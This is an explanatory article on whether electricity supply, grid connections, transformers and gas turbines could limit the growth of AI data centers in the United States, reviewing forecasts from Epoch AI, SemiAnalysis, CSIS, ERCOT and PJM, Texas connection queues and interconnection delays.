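# Could energy shortages delay the growth of AI?

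## What does it mean to say that energy limits AI?

Training and running AI systems takes large amounts of electricity, and AI companies now plan sites that draw as much power as a city. Some analysts and executives think a lack of electricity, or of the equipment that generates and delivers it, will slow the growth of AI before a lack of chips or money does. The debate centers on the United States, where a large share of the world's AI computing takes place.

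An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and then run them for users (inference). Most of the calculation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialized chips, which sit close together in tall cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. *What you need to know about AI data centers* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia that holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the AI chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors.

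The industry measures the size of AI data centers in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Chip counts are less useful because each generation of chips computes more and draws a different amount of power, while a site's electrical supply sets a lasting limit on what it can run. Seattle uses about 1 GW on average, and Epoch AI expects the data center OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, to need about as much.

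### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, measured here in gigawatts (GW). Energy is power added up over time, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW load running for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. The US generated about 4,528 TWh in 2025, according to federal data that Richter (2026) reports in *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity. US Power Generation by Source in 2025*. That is an average of about 517 GW.

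Converting terawatt-hours into gigawatts is harder for data centers than dividing by the hours in a year, because a data center needs a grid connection large enough for its highest draw, plus a margin for backup and maintenance. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, that US data centers of all kinds used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of national consumption. That is an average of 22 GW. They put average use of grid connections at around 50 percent of capacity, though they describe this figure as poorly documented. At that rate, 192 TWh implies about 44 GW of connections, so two articles can give figures that differ by a factor of two for the same data centers.

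A grid can generate ample energy over a year and still have too few power plants to meet demand on a few very hot afternoons or freezing mornings. A data center that runs around the clock adds to demand during those hours, unless its owner agrees to cut back.

The chips use less than half of the power a site draws. Epoch AI calculated the rest from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load. For each watt the GPUs use, the whole server uses 1.53 watts. Network switches and management computers add 14% to that. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40%, which brings the total to 2.44 watts. A site with 1 GW of supply therefore has about 410 megawatts (MW) for its GPUs, while cooling, lighting and losses take nearly 290 MW. Real sites vary, partly because some cooling systems are twice as efficient as others.

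Epoch AI estimated, using a rounded multiplier of 2.5, that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. This figure assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, so it overstates consumption. Epoch AI estimates that average use at large AI sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

### From gas well to chip

Developers often choose natural gas to power new data centers because it is fairly cheap and available at all hours, and gas plants are quick to build. Pipelines carry the gas from wells to a power plant, where a turbine burns it and spins a generator. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission lines, and other transformers lower it near the data center. A shortage can arise at any of these steps.

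| Link | What a shortage looks like | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas well | Fuel becomes dearer for everyone who burns gas | More drilling |
| Pipeline | Gas is cheap at the field but cannot reach the plant | Permits and new pipe, or a site nearer the gas |
| Turbine | Fuel and land are ready, with no machine to use them | More factory capacity, or other kinds of generator |
| Transmission line | One region has spare power that another cannot use | New lines, or generation beside the data center |
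| Transformer and switchgear | The line reaches the site, but the site cannot draw from it | More factory output, or imports |
| Building and cooling | Power reaches the fence, and the chips have nowhere to go | Construction crews and cooling equipment |
| Chip | A powered building stands empty | More chip and memory production |

In public debate, the word "power" tends to cover several different constraints. In CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law" and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, for instance, Maryam Khan Cope calls power the significant binding constraint on AI, then lists grid connections, transmission, transformers, switchgear, cooling, water and permits among the bottlenecks. Cheap gas does not shorten the wait for a transformer, which was 24 to 30 months before the AI build-out and now reaches four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a 2026 commentary from DRI,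 a research institute at New York University. A government that wanted to address these bottlenecks would need to know which of them came first.

### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits the pace of growth, so that adding more of any other input would not speed it up. Suppose that in one year factories deliver chips that need 20 GW, including overhead, while utilities and builders bring 15 GW of power to finished data centers. Then 15 GW of chips run and 5 GW sit in storage. Ordering more chips would only increase the number in storage. Each extra gigawatt of power would let another gigawatt of chips run until power reached 20 GW. Beyond that, chips would be the binding constraint and any further power would go unused.

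The example leaves out some things that soften the limit. Computing can grow even when the power supply doesn't, because chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, so 15 GW of new chips can do about 1.4 times the work of 15 GW of the previous year's chips. Companies short of power also have reason to install their most efficient chips first. And if the missing 5 GW arrives six months late, the owner loses the use of a quarter of the new chips for half a year, which is serious for the owner but far from a halt.

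People who say that energy limits AI may mean that power is expensive, delayed, or unavailable. Expense is the smallest obstacle of the three. At an illustrative price of $100 per megawatt-hour, 1 GW of power for a year costs about $880 million. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, estimates that an AI cloud business can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year from the same gigawatt. If the price of power doubled, the added cost would be less than a tenth of that revenue.

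Delay costs far more. On the same estimate, opening a 400 MW data center six months early is worth $2 billion or more in revenue, which explains why Elon Musk's xAI powered its first large cluster with truck-mounted gas turbines and engines instead of waiting for the grid. A particular site may well be unable to buy power at any price in a particular year. That is much less plausible for a whole country over a decade, and the writers who have argued most strongly that energy limits AI do not believe it of the United States.

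### The argument

Set out as premises, the case runs as follows.

1. The capability of AI systems depends on how much computing goes into them.
2. Computing needs electric power.
3. The supply of power to data centers grows more slowly than the supply of chips.
4. Substitutes, such as power plants at the data center itself or agreements to cut demand at peak hours, come too slowly or in too small amounts to close the gap.
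5. Therefore AI capability arrives later than it would have with ample power.

Few people in the field dispute that capability depends on computing or that computing needs power, but the tie between them is loose. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) has a worked example. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 1,700 watts each with overhead, for a total of 27 MW. If trends held, the largest training run of 2030 would involve 5,000 times as much calculation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, simpler number formats to double the gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together those factors make 24, and 5,000 divided by 24 is roughly 200, so the run would need about 6 GW. (The longer duration lowers the power the run needs at any moment. It saves no energy.)

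Most of the dispute is over how the supply of power compares with the supply of chips, and percentage growth rates are a poor guide to this. US generation grew by 3.0 percent in 2025, while *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) reports that data center power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. But AI still accounts for only a few percent of US consumption, so one more doubling would require only a few percent more electricity, though several in a row would require a great deal more. The comparison that matters is between the gigawatts of power that reach finished data centers in a year and the gigawatts of chips that arrive to use them.

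The conclusion also makes an unstated assumption about which work a company would cut when power runs short. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each accounted for about a third of AI power demand. A company could protect its largest training run by serving fewer users, and the shortage would then raise prices or slow service well before it led to weaker models.

### How the argument developed

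In March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote that a lack of data center capacity was holding back AI construction more than a lack of chips. The idea reached a wider public that June through *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects that the power needed by the largest training clusters will keep growing tenfold every two years, to 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030, which is more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner judged power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply, but thought the US could provide enough. Aschenbrenner estimated that fueling the 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year. Turbines would be harder,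 but Aschenbrenner assumed that large gas plants would take about two years to build.

A more systematic study, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. It measured training runs in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ of them.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
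|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over many US sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays inherent in sequential calculation | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that power was likely to limit AI training first, and chip production next. The study found that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, enough for training to keep growing about fourfold a year until then, so it did not forecast a slowdown, although readers often thought it did. The estimated ranges for power and chips overlap so widely that their order is a best guess. A company willing to pay for new power stations could power larger runs if it planned three to five years ahead.

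The boldest version of the claim that energy limits AI appears in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, Majkut et al., 2025), published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity and centers on speed-to-power, the time a site must wait for electricity. It reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and says the largest cloud companies could not find enough electricity even for the chips they already owned.

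Their explanation depends on the gap between a power plant's rated output and its accredited capacity, which is the output a grid operator counts on when the risk of a shortage is highest. Rated capacity in the United States grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. But PJM, the country's largest grid operator, credits a coal plant with 84 percent of its rating, a gas plant with 78 percent, onshore wind with 34 percent and solar with 13 percent. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. When McGeady and colleagues applied the percentages to the whole country, they found that dependable capacity had stagnated since 2010 and might have fallen. The problem had gone unnoticed because demand was flat. They concluded that the country had effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers would need a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

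The CSIS paper is good evidence that developers put speed ahead of price, but weaker evidence of how much computing the shortage held back. It does not count idle chips, and its national adjustment is rough, as McGeady and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI, which stands to gain from faster permits, paid for the work. The paper also treats the shortage as a delay throughout. McGeady and colleagues call access to fuel a "nonissue" and attribute the delay to turbines. A project that ordered its equipment in early 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030, a much longer wait than Aschenbrenner had assumed nine months earlier. They describe the engineering as "not difficult" and point out that US companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005.

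In 2025, Anthropic told policymakers that the US AI sector was on track to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and called this a significant challenge. Also in 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice what was added the previous year (51 GW, according to the newsletter ruima). Both companies were asking for government help, so their numbers deserve some caution.

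On a podcast that the press reported in early November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's biggest problem was power, and spoke of chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". This is awkward for a chief executive to admit, which makes it more credible. But in the fuller quotation in TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, he said Microsoft lacked "warm shells". According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella: Power shortage, not GPU inventory, is the problem*, these are empty data center buildings with power and other infrastructure in place. Nadella was describing a shortage of finished, electrified buildings, and his remark doesn't show how much of the delay came from the grid and how much from construction.

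Others expect power to hold AI back far less than this. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 essay that almost everyone had overrated the problem. SemiAnalysis also expects a smaller effect, because companies can generate their own electricity from gas. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (September 2026), its analysts Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros counted 75 GW of firm orders in the supply chain for such generation.

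## How much power will AI need, and can the forecasts be trusted?

Chipmakers publish their sales, but few owners of AI data centers publish how much power they use, so estimates of AI's total demand usually start from chips. Epoch AI calculated its figure of about 30 GW worldwide for the end of 2025 by counting the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold since 2022. It multiplied the number of each type by the chip's rated power, which is roughly the most the chip can draw continuously, then applied the overhead multiplier of 2.5.

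The same steps work for any number of chips. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated power of 700 watts. One million of them can draw 0.7 GW, and the whole data center can draw 2.5 times that, or 1.75 GW. If the site runs at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, as large AI sites typically do, it uses 9 to 12 TWh a year, or 0.2 to 0.3 percent of US electricity generation.

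Several inputs to the 30 GW estimate are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind it, gives the multiplier as roughly 2, which would lower the estimate to 24 GW. The database also includes some delivered chips that are not yet running in a data center, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. So 30 GW is probably nearer to the top of the range than the middle.

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives its power capacity as about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power capacity roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more work per watt.

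By late 2026, the world's AI data centers probably had a total power capacity of 40 to 60 GW. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share of the 86 sites it then tracked at 44 percent of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites account for 44 to 50 percent, the world total is 41 to 46 GW. Counting chips gives a similar result. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 *New York Times* article that put the number of AI chips in data centers at about 20 million, doubling roughly every nine months. At 1.75 kilowatts per chip, the figure for an H100, AI chips needed 35 GW in July and would need close to 50 GW by early December. Doubling the 2025 estimate of 30 GW, in line with recent growth, gives 60 GW. These methods are not fully independent, because the *Times* also took its chip count from Epoch AI.

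### Two ways to forecast

A bottom-up forecast starts with buildings and chips. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes a model that follows US data centers building by building. The analysts compare the result with a forecast of chip supply and with the revenue AI companies could earn from the computing. Satellite images help show whether an announced site is really under construction. The method works best one or two years ahead. Few of the buildings that will open in 2030 exist yet, so a forecast for that year depends mostly on assumptions about chips and money.

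A top-down forecast starts with requests for electricity. A developer who wants a large connection applies to the local utility, the utility reports the load it expects, and the grid operator adds up the reports. Planners need this information to decide which substation a new transmission line should connect to. But a request costs little and commits the developer to almost nothing.

To reach its figure of 50 GW by 2028, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) compared outside projections, including ones from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the research institute RAND, and assumed the US would account for roughly half of the world total. It also estimated that a handful of US companies would need 20 to 25 GW to train their most advanced models, and that running models for users would take at least as much again. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system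 stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method. It assumed that each of six large technology companies would expand its sites by 15, 25 or 35 percent a year, and compared the result with a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

The forecasts below differ in what they measure and how much growth they predict. PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs it for most of Texas. The Texas figures come from ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) and *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), a study of electricity investment that also covers PJM. The RAND figures come from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

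| Forecaster and date | Area and users | What it measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | US, AI only | Capacity | At least 50 GW in 2028 |
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | US, all data centers | Capacity | 74 to 132 GW in 2028 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 | US, all data centers | Capacity added in the year | 21 GW in 2026, 84 GW in 2030 |
| RAND, early 2025 | World, AI only | Capacity | 68 GW in 2027, up to 327 GW in 2030 |
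| IEA, 2025 | World, all data centers | Energy per year | 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | World, six companies | Energy per year | 239 to 295 TWh in 2030 |
| ERCOT, April 2026, from requests | Texas, all electricity users | Peak demand | 278 GW in 2029, 368 GW in 2032 |
| ERCOT, later in 2026 | Texas, all electricity users | Peak demand | 175 GW in 2032 |
| PJM, 2026 | PJM region, all electricity users | Change in forecast demand | About 2 GW more in 2028–29 than previously forecast |

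Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues do not say whether 84 GW is one year's addition or a running total. It is almost certainly one year's, because they expect data centers to buy more than 50 GW of on-site generating equipment a year by 2029. If additions rise evenly from 21 GW to 84 GW, they total about 260 GW over the five years.

SemiAnalysis's forecast is very hard to reconcile with the IEA's. The IEA's 945 TWh for 2030 is an average of 108 GW, which implies about 216 GW of connected capacity if data centers use half of it on average. SemiAnalysis expects the US alone to add more than that in five years, even though the IEA's figure covers the whole world and includes everything already built. The difference in units can't explain a gap that wide. SemiAnalysis has more recent and more detailed data, but it also sells its models to investors and equipment suppliers, who have a stake in the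 boom.

Berkeley Lab's range for 2028, 74 to 132 GW, is easier to check against past growth. At 50 percent average use, it equals 324 to 578 TWh a year. Crosier and colleagues report that US data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and more than 200 TWh in 2025, or growth of about 15 percent a year. Reaching the bottom of the range would take about 17 percent a year from 2025, slightly above that trend. Reaching the top would take about 42 percent a year, so AI, which is growing much faster than other computing, would soon have to account for most of the total.

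All of these forecasts assume that growth in AI's power demand will slow down, but they differ on when demand will stop doubling every year. If it kept doubling from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach 960 GW by the end of 2030, almost twice the average output of all US power plants combined.

### Why request queues overstate demand

Texas has the best-documented example. Large users had asked ERCOT, the state's grid operator, for 63 GW of connections by the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The total had passed 410 GW by April 2026, when the highest demand ever recorded on the whole Texas grid was about 85 GW. In late July it stood at 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Patel (2026), *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, in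 the trade magazine *POWER*.

Most of these projects had barely started. In a breakdown of the queue from spring 2026, ERCOT (2026) sorted 445.8 GW of requests by how far each had come:

| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| Developer has submitted no studies | 321 |
| ERCOT is reviewing the studies | 93.7 |
| Project has met the study requirements | 22 |
| Project has approval to draw power but is not operating | 3.2 |
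| Project is drawing power | 5.9 |

Little more than 1 percent of the requested power was in use. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) compared the queue with the projects SemiAnalysis could verify and classed 311 GW of the 410 GW as "phantom" demand. It estimates that large users across the United States have requested more than a terawatt (1,000 GW), about twice the country's average electricity use.

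Developers have good reason to request power they may never use, because a site with a promised grid connection is worth far more than one without. A landowner can therefore apply first and look for a customer later. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus whose developer, Energy Abundance, planned to open the first 300 MW in 2026. The company's website had little besides a contact button, and satellite images showed no work at the proposed location.

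One real project can also appear in the queue several times. According to Clean Power Press (2026), a minor trade site, some developers apply at several substations for the same campus to keep their options open. If a company needs 1 GW and applies for it in three places, the queue grows by 3 GW. The same can happen when rival developers compete to house one AI company's chips, because each needs to offer a site with power.

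Applications are also cheap. Senate Bill 6 (SB6), a 2025 Texas law, tried to change that. Developers of large projects must now show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for the grid study, and accept rules that require them to cut demand when the grid is short of power. The fee won't deter a serious company, since a 1 GW AI data center earning $10 billion a year makes that much in about five minutes. The land requirement probably matters more. It removes applicants who have no site and makes duplicate applications expensive, because each one needs its own land.

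Knuhtsen and colleagues think speculative filings began to slow once the law took effect. The totals only partly support this. The queue's growth slowed from roughly 37 GW a month between November 2025 and April 2026 to about 20 GW a month from then until late July, but that still added more than the city of Seattle's average demand every two days.

ERCOT then designed a stricter filter, Batch Zero, in which it studies projects of 75 MW or more together instead of one after another. It accepts mature projects in full (Base Load), examines how much of the next group the grid can serve (Studied Load), and defers the rest to a later batch (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify in the first two categories. Developers submitted about 205 GW, according to a lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026), so more than half of the queue did not enter.

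These filters give similar results. SemiAnalysis's count leaves about 100 GW of credible requests, ERCOT expected about the same, and projects totaling 125 GW in the spring queue had at least submitted studies. Discarding three quarters of the requests still leaves more new demand than the Texas grid has ever served at once. Some of those projects will fail too, and the rest will take years to reach full power.

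Texas has not finished sorting these projects. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection and told officials to approve no more until it was complete. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the first 300 projects will wait until mid-December. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that state regulators had already decided to rebuild the long-term forecast on the Base Load total, and that officials warned the pause could also affect the forecast.

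### How earlier forecasts turned out

Texas's request-based forecast, which adds up utilities' reports, was about 21 GW too high only three months ahead. In April 2026, it put that summer's peak at about 112 GW. ERCOT's own staff expected between 90.5 and 98 GW, Utility Dive reported, and ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said the long-term forecast was higher than the growth ERCOT expected. Demand reached 91.1 GW on July 22, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026), and Crosier and colleagues still gave the record as 91 GW in September. The Texas peak would have to triple in three years to reach the forecast's figure for 2029, but it rose by less than 6 GW in the three years before 2026.

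Overestimates of computing's electricity use go back much further. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of US electricity within a decade. In 2018 data centers used 1.9 percent. Computers in homes and offices add to that share, but nowhere near enough to bring it to half. Computing grew vastly through the 2010s, but data centers' electricity use rose only modestly because companies moved their work from small, wasteful server rooms into large cloud data centers, and chips and cooling improved. National electricity demand grew by less than 1 percent a year.

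That history is a reason to distrust the headlines of the AI boom. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) collects several, including "America is running out of power". But forecasters who expected demand to stay as steady as it was in the 2010s were also wrong. In 2023 the equipment maker Schneider Electric predicted that AI data centers would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028. On Epoch AI's figures, AI data centers passed that range by the end of 2025, even with the lower multiplier. In early 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would need 80 GW worldwide in 2028, or about 110 GW with cooling and electrical losses. If the world total doubles again in 2027, it will reach 80 to 120 GW a year earlier than SemiAnalysis forecast.

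RAND's forecast has been closer so far. Its estimate for 2025 was 21 GW, compared with Epoch AI's 24 to 30 GW. Steady growth from there to its 2027 figure would mean about 38 GW in 2026, slightly below what the evidence for late 2026 suggests. In this small sample, forecasts of AI's own power needs have been low, while the forecast that added up utility requests was much too high.

The forecasts faced a sudden challenge in late January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with a model that reportedly needed a small fraction of the usual chips. John Quigley, a former Pennsylvania environment secretary, argued in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy essay *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek* that the model had "demolished the justification" for a rush to build gas plants. He conceded that people would probably use AI more in the long run if it became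 cheaper, but expected demand to ease before then.

Use increased almost at once. DeepSeek's methods let companies do more with each chip, but the companies still bought more chips. Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* reports that the alarm faded within months. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found that the power needed for the largest training runs was still more than doubling each year. OpenAI's total power capacity tripled during 2025.

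Efficiency held power demand down in the 2010s but has not done so since, because computing has grown faster than efficiency has improved. The growth in power demand equals the growth in computing divided by the growth in computing per watt. OpenAI's computing has grown about fourfold a year, while AI hardware becomes about 1.4 times as efficient each year. Dividing the two gives 2.9, close to the tripling in power that OpenAI disclosed. Growth in computing would have to fall to about 40 percent a year for efficiency alone to hold power demand flat. A better algorithm can slow growth that much only if its owner uses it to save money instead of building a stronger model or serving more users.

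### What an error would change

If the high forecasts are wrong, the case for a national shortage would be weaker, but by less than the size of the Texas error suggests. A shortage occurs when chips arrive and there is no power to run them, and nobody has bought chips for data centers that won't be built. Removing 311 GW of requests for such data centers from the Texas queue therefore frees no electricity for the remaining projects. Their requests still total about 100 GW, in a state that added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025.

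Phantom requests can also hold up real projects. When engineers study applications one at a time, each study depends on which earlier projects will go ahead, so they may have to repeat it when one drops out. Fewer phantom requests would shorten the wait even without new power plants.

Doubtful forecasts affect the supply of electricity too, because investors hesitate to build plants for customers who may not appear. Crosier and colleagues explore this with a simplified model of the Texas market, in which the price settles where demand equals supply:

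*I* × *F*₁(*P*) + *X* × *F*₂(*P*) = *S*

Here *S* is the available generating capacity and *P* is the price. *I* is the demand from ordinary customers and *X* the demand from data centers at a starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour. The functions *F*₁ and *F*₂ describe how each group's demand falls as the price rises. Crosier and colleagues assume that ordinary customers would stop buying at $70 and data centers only at $150. They start with 55 GW of ordinary demand and 8 GW from data centers, then add 6 GW of data center demand each year. If no one builds new plants, the average price doubles in ten years.

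A high price should attract new plants, but each new plant lowers the price that its owner's existing plants earn. In the model, an investor can therefore earn the most by no longer building while demand is still rising, and uncertainty about future demand further weakens the incentive to build. The model leaves out plant failures, retirements and transmission limits, so its prices are only illustrative. Still, PJM may have the same problem. Its demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2 GW, but its July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply.

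Forecasts that are too low do longer-lasting damage than forecasts that are too high. Companies can order more chips within a year or two, while a gas plant ordered in early 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. A utility that planned in 2023 for slow growth can't make up the lost time by paying more in 2026. But if a utility builds too much, its other customers may pay for idle plants, whereas if it builds too little, AI companies have to wait. State regulators answer to those other customers, which gives them a reason to prefer cautious forecasts.

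The SemiAnalysis forecast of 84 GW for 2030 needs particular care as evidence of a shortage. It predicts what companies will build, and it assumes that from 2028 they will power well over half of their new data centers with their own generators. Subtracting the grid's expected growth from the 84 GW therefore gives an estimate of how much on-site power companies will need. Whether AI is delayed depends on whether they can get that power.

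## Why can't the grid supply it in time?

A new data center needs lines and equipment that can carry power to the site, and enough power plants to serve it when everyone else's demand peaks. Both can take longer to build than the data center. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 36 months as the typical construction time for a data center and 5 to 10 years for the work on the grid.

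### Connecting a 500 MW data center

A 500 MW site can draw about half as much power as Seattle uses on average. Local distribution lines can't carry that much, so the site needs its own substation on the high-voltage transmission network. The steps to connect it overlap, and how long they take varies a great deal from place to place.

| Step | What happens | Rough time | Where it slips |
|---|---|---|---|
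| Request | The developer applies, shows control of the land and pays for a study | About two months to check the application | Incomplete applications, or a wait for the next round of studies |
| Study | Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new load added | One year or more | Other projects drop out and engineers repeat the work |
| Network upgrades | The utility strengthens lines and substations or builds new ones | Four to eight years for a new transmission line | Permits, land and objections from residents |
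| Transformers and breakers | Factories build the equipment to order | Three to four years for large transformers | Full order books |
| Energization | Crews test the connection, and the site raises its draw in stages | No standard time | Failed tests, or one missing piece of equipment |

The two-month figure comes from *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets and transmission between states. The order approved a fast track for new power plants in PJM, so the figure is only a rough guide for data centers.

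In the study, engineers identify every line or transformer that the new load would push past its limit, then estimate what the upgrades would cost. The developer can then withdraw or continue to a further study, in which engineers design the physical connection and give another price. Construction of the upgrades begins only after the developer signs an agreement. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) gives a median of 34 months from request to agreement for power plants that signed in 2023. Data centers go through a separate but similar process. PJM now wants to finish its studies in a year (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

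Repeating a study after a withdrawal can change the cost of the upgrades as well as the schedule. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a repeated study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm had started running.

A site's wait for power depends most on whether it needs a new transmission line. New transmission takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). A site near a strong substation with spare capacity can avoid that wait, but it still needs transformers, and circuit breakers to cut the power when something fails. Song and colleagues report from IEA data that average waits for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for power-plant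 transformers at three to four years, up from about 18 months.

If the developer orders transformers only after a one-year study, a 500 MW site that needs no new line takes four to five years to connect. A new line raises that to five to nine years. These estimates are crude, but they roughly match the overall waits Song and colleagues list: seven years in Virginia, five in Atlanta and two and a half in Dallas. The wait in Dallas is too short for a developer to have followed every step in order. Developers can save time by ordering equipment before the study ends, but they risk owning transformers they can't use.

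Utilities also postpone the delivery dates they promise. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a pattern they say is familiar to all data center operators, in which a utility agrees to deliver 500 MW in 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because transformers, breakers or network upgrades will not be ready. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud business earns $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt each year, so going without 500 MW for two years would cost it that much. The utility often pays no penalty, while the developer may have to post large deposits or promise to pay for power whether or not it uses it.

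### Headroom and the PJM auctions

A finished connection does not guarantee that the region has enough power plants. Planners measure this with headroom:

Headroom = accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserves

Accredited capacity is the dependable part of each plant's rated output, and reserves cover plant failures and unexpectedly high demand. A region with negative headroom has less backup than its own standard requires. It can still meet demand, but the risk of outages is higher.

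PJM buys most of its capacity in auctions, where plant owners promise to be available in a future year in return for payment. The December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, was the first sign of how large the gap had become. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), the auction secured about 134.5 GW of accredited capacity, and utilities that supply their own customers committed another 11.3 GW, for a total of 145.8 GW.

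The amount PJM needed follows from a formula in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters*:

Requirement = forecast peak × (1 + target reserve margin) × average accreditation

PJM forecast a peak of about 164.6 GW. Its target margin was 20 percent, which it calculates will limit shortages to about one day in ten years. On average, PJM credited capacity at about 77 percent of its rated output. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.77 gives roughly 0.926, the factor PJM applied to the forecast peak to get a requirement of 152.4 GW.

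The requirement is smaller than the peak because PJM states it in discounted gigawatts. A gas plant that PJM credits with 78 percent of its rating will usually produce more than that on a hot afternoon, so subtracting the full peak from the discounted total would exaggerate the shortage.

The same shortage is easier to see in rated capacity. A 20 percent margin over 164.6 GW requires 197.5 GW of plants. PJM secured about 189.1 GW, a margin of 14.9 percent, which left it 8.4 GW short, or about 6.5 GW at 77 percent accreditation. The margin usually quoted, 14.4 percent, leaves out the utilities that supply themselves. Some accounts, including one by the American Public Power Association, put the shortage at 6.6 GW because they do not subtract about 0.1 GW of demand from customers who agreed to use less when prices are high.

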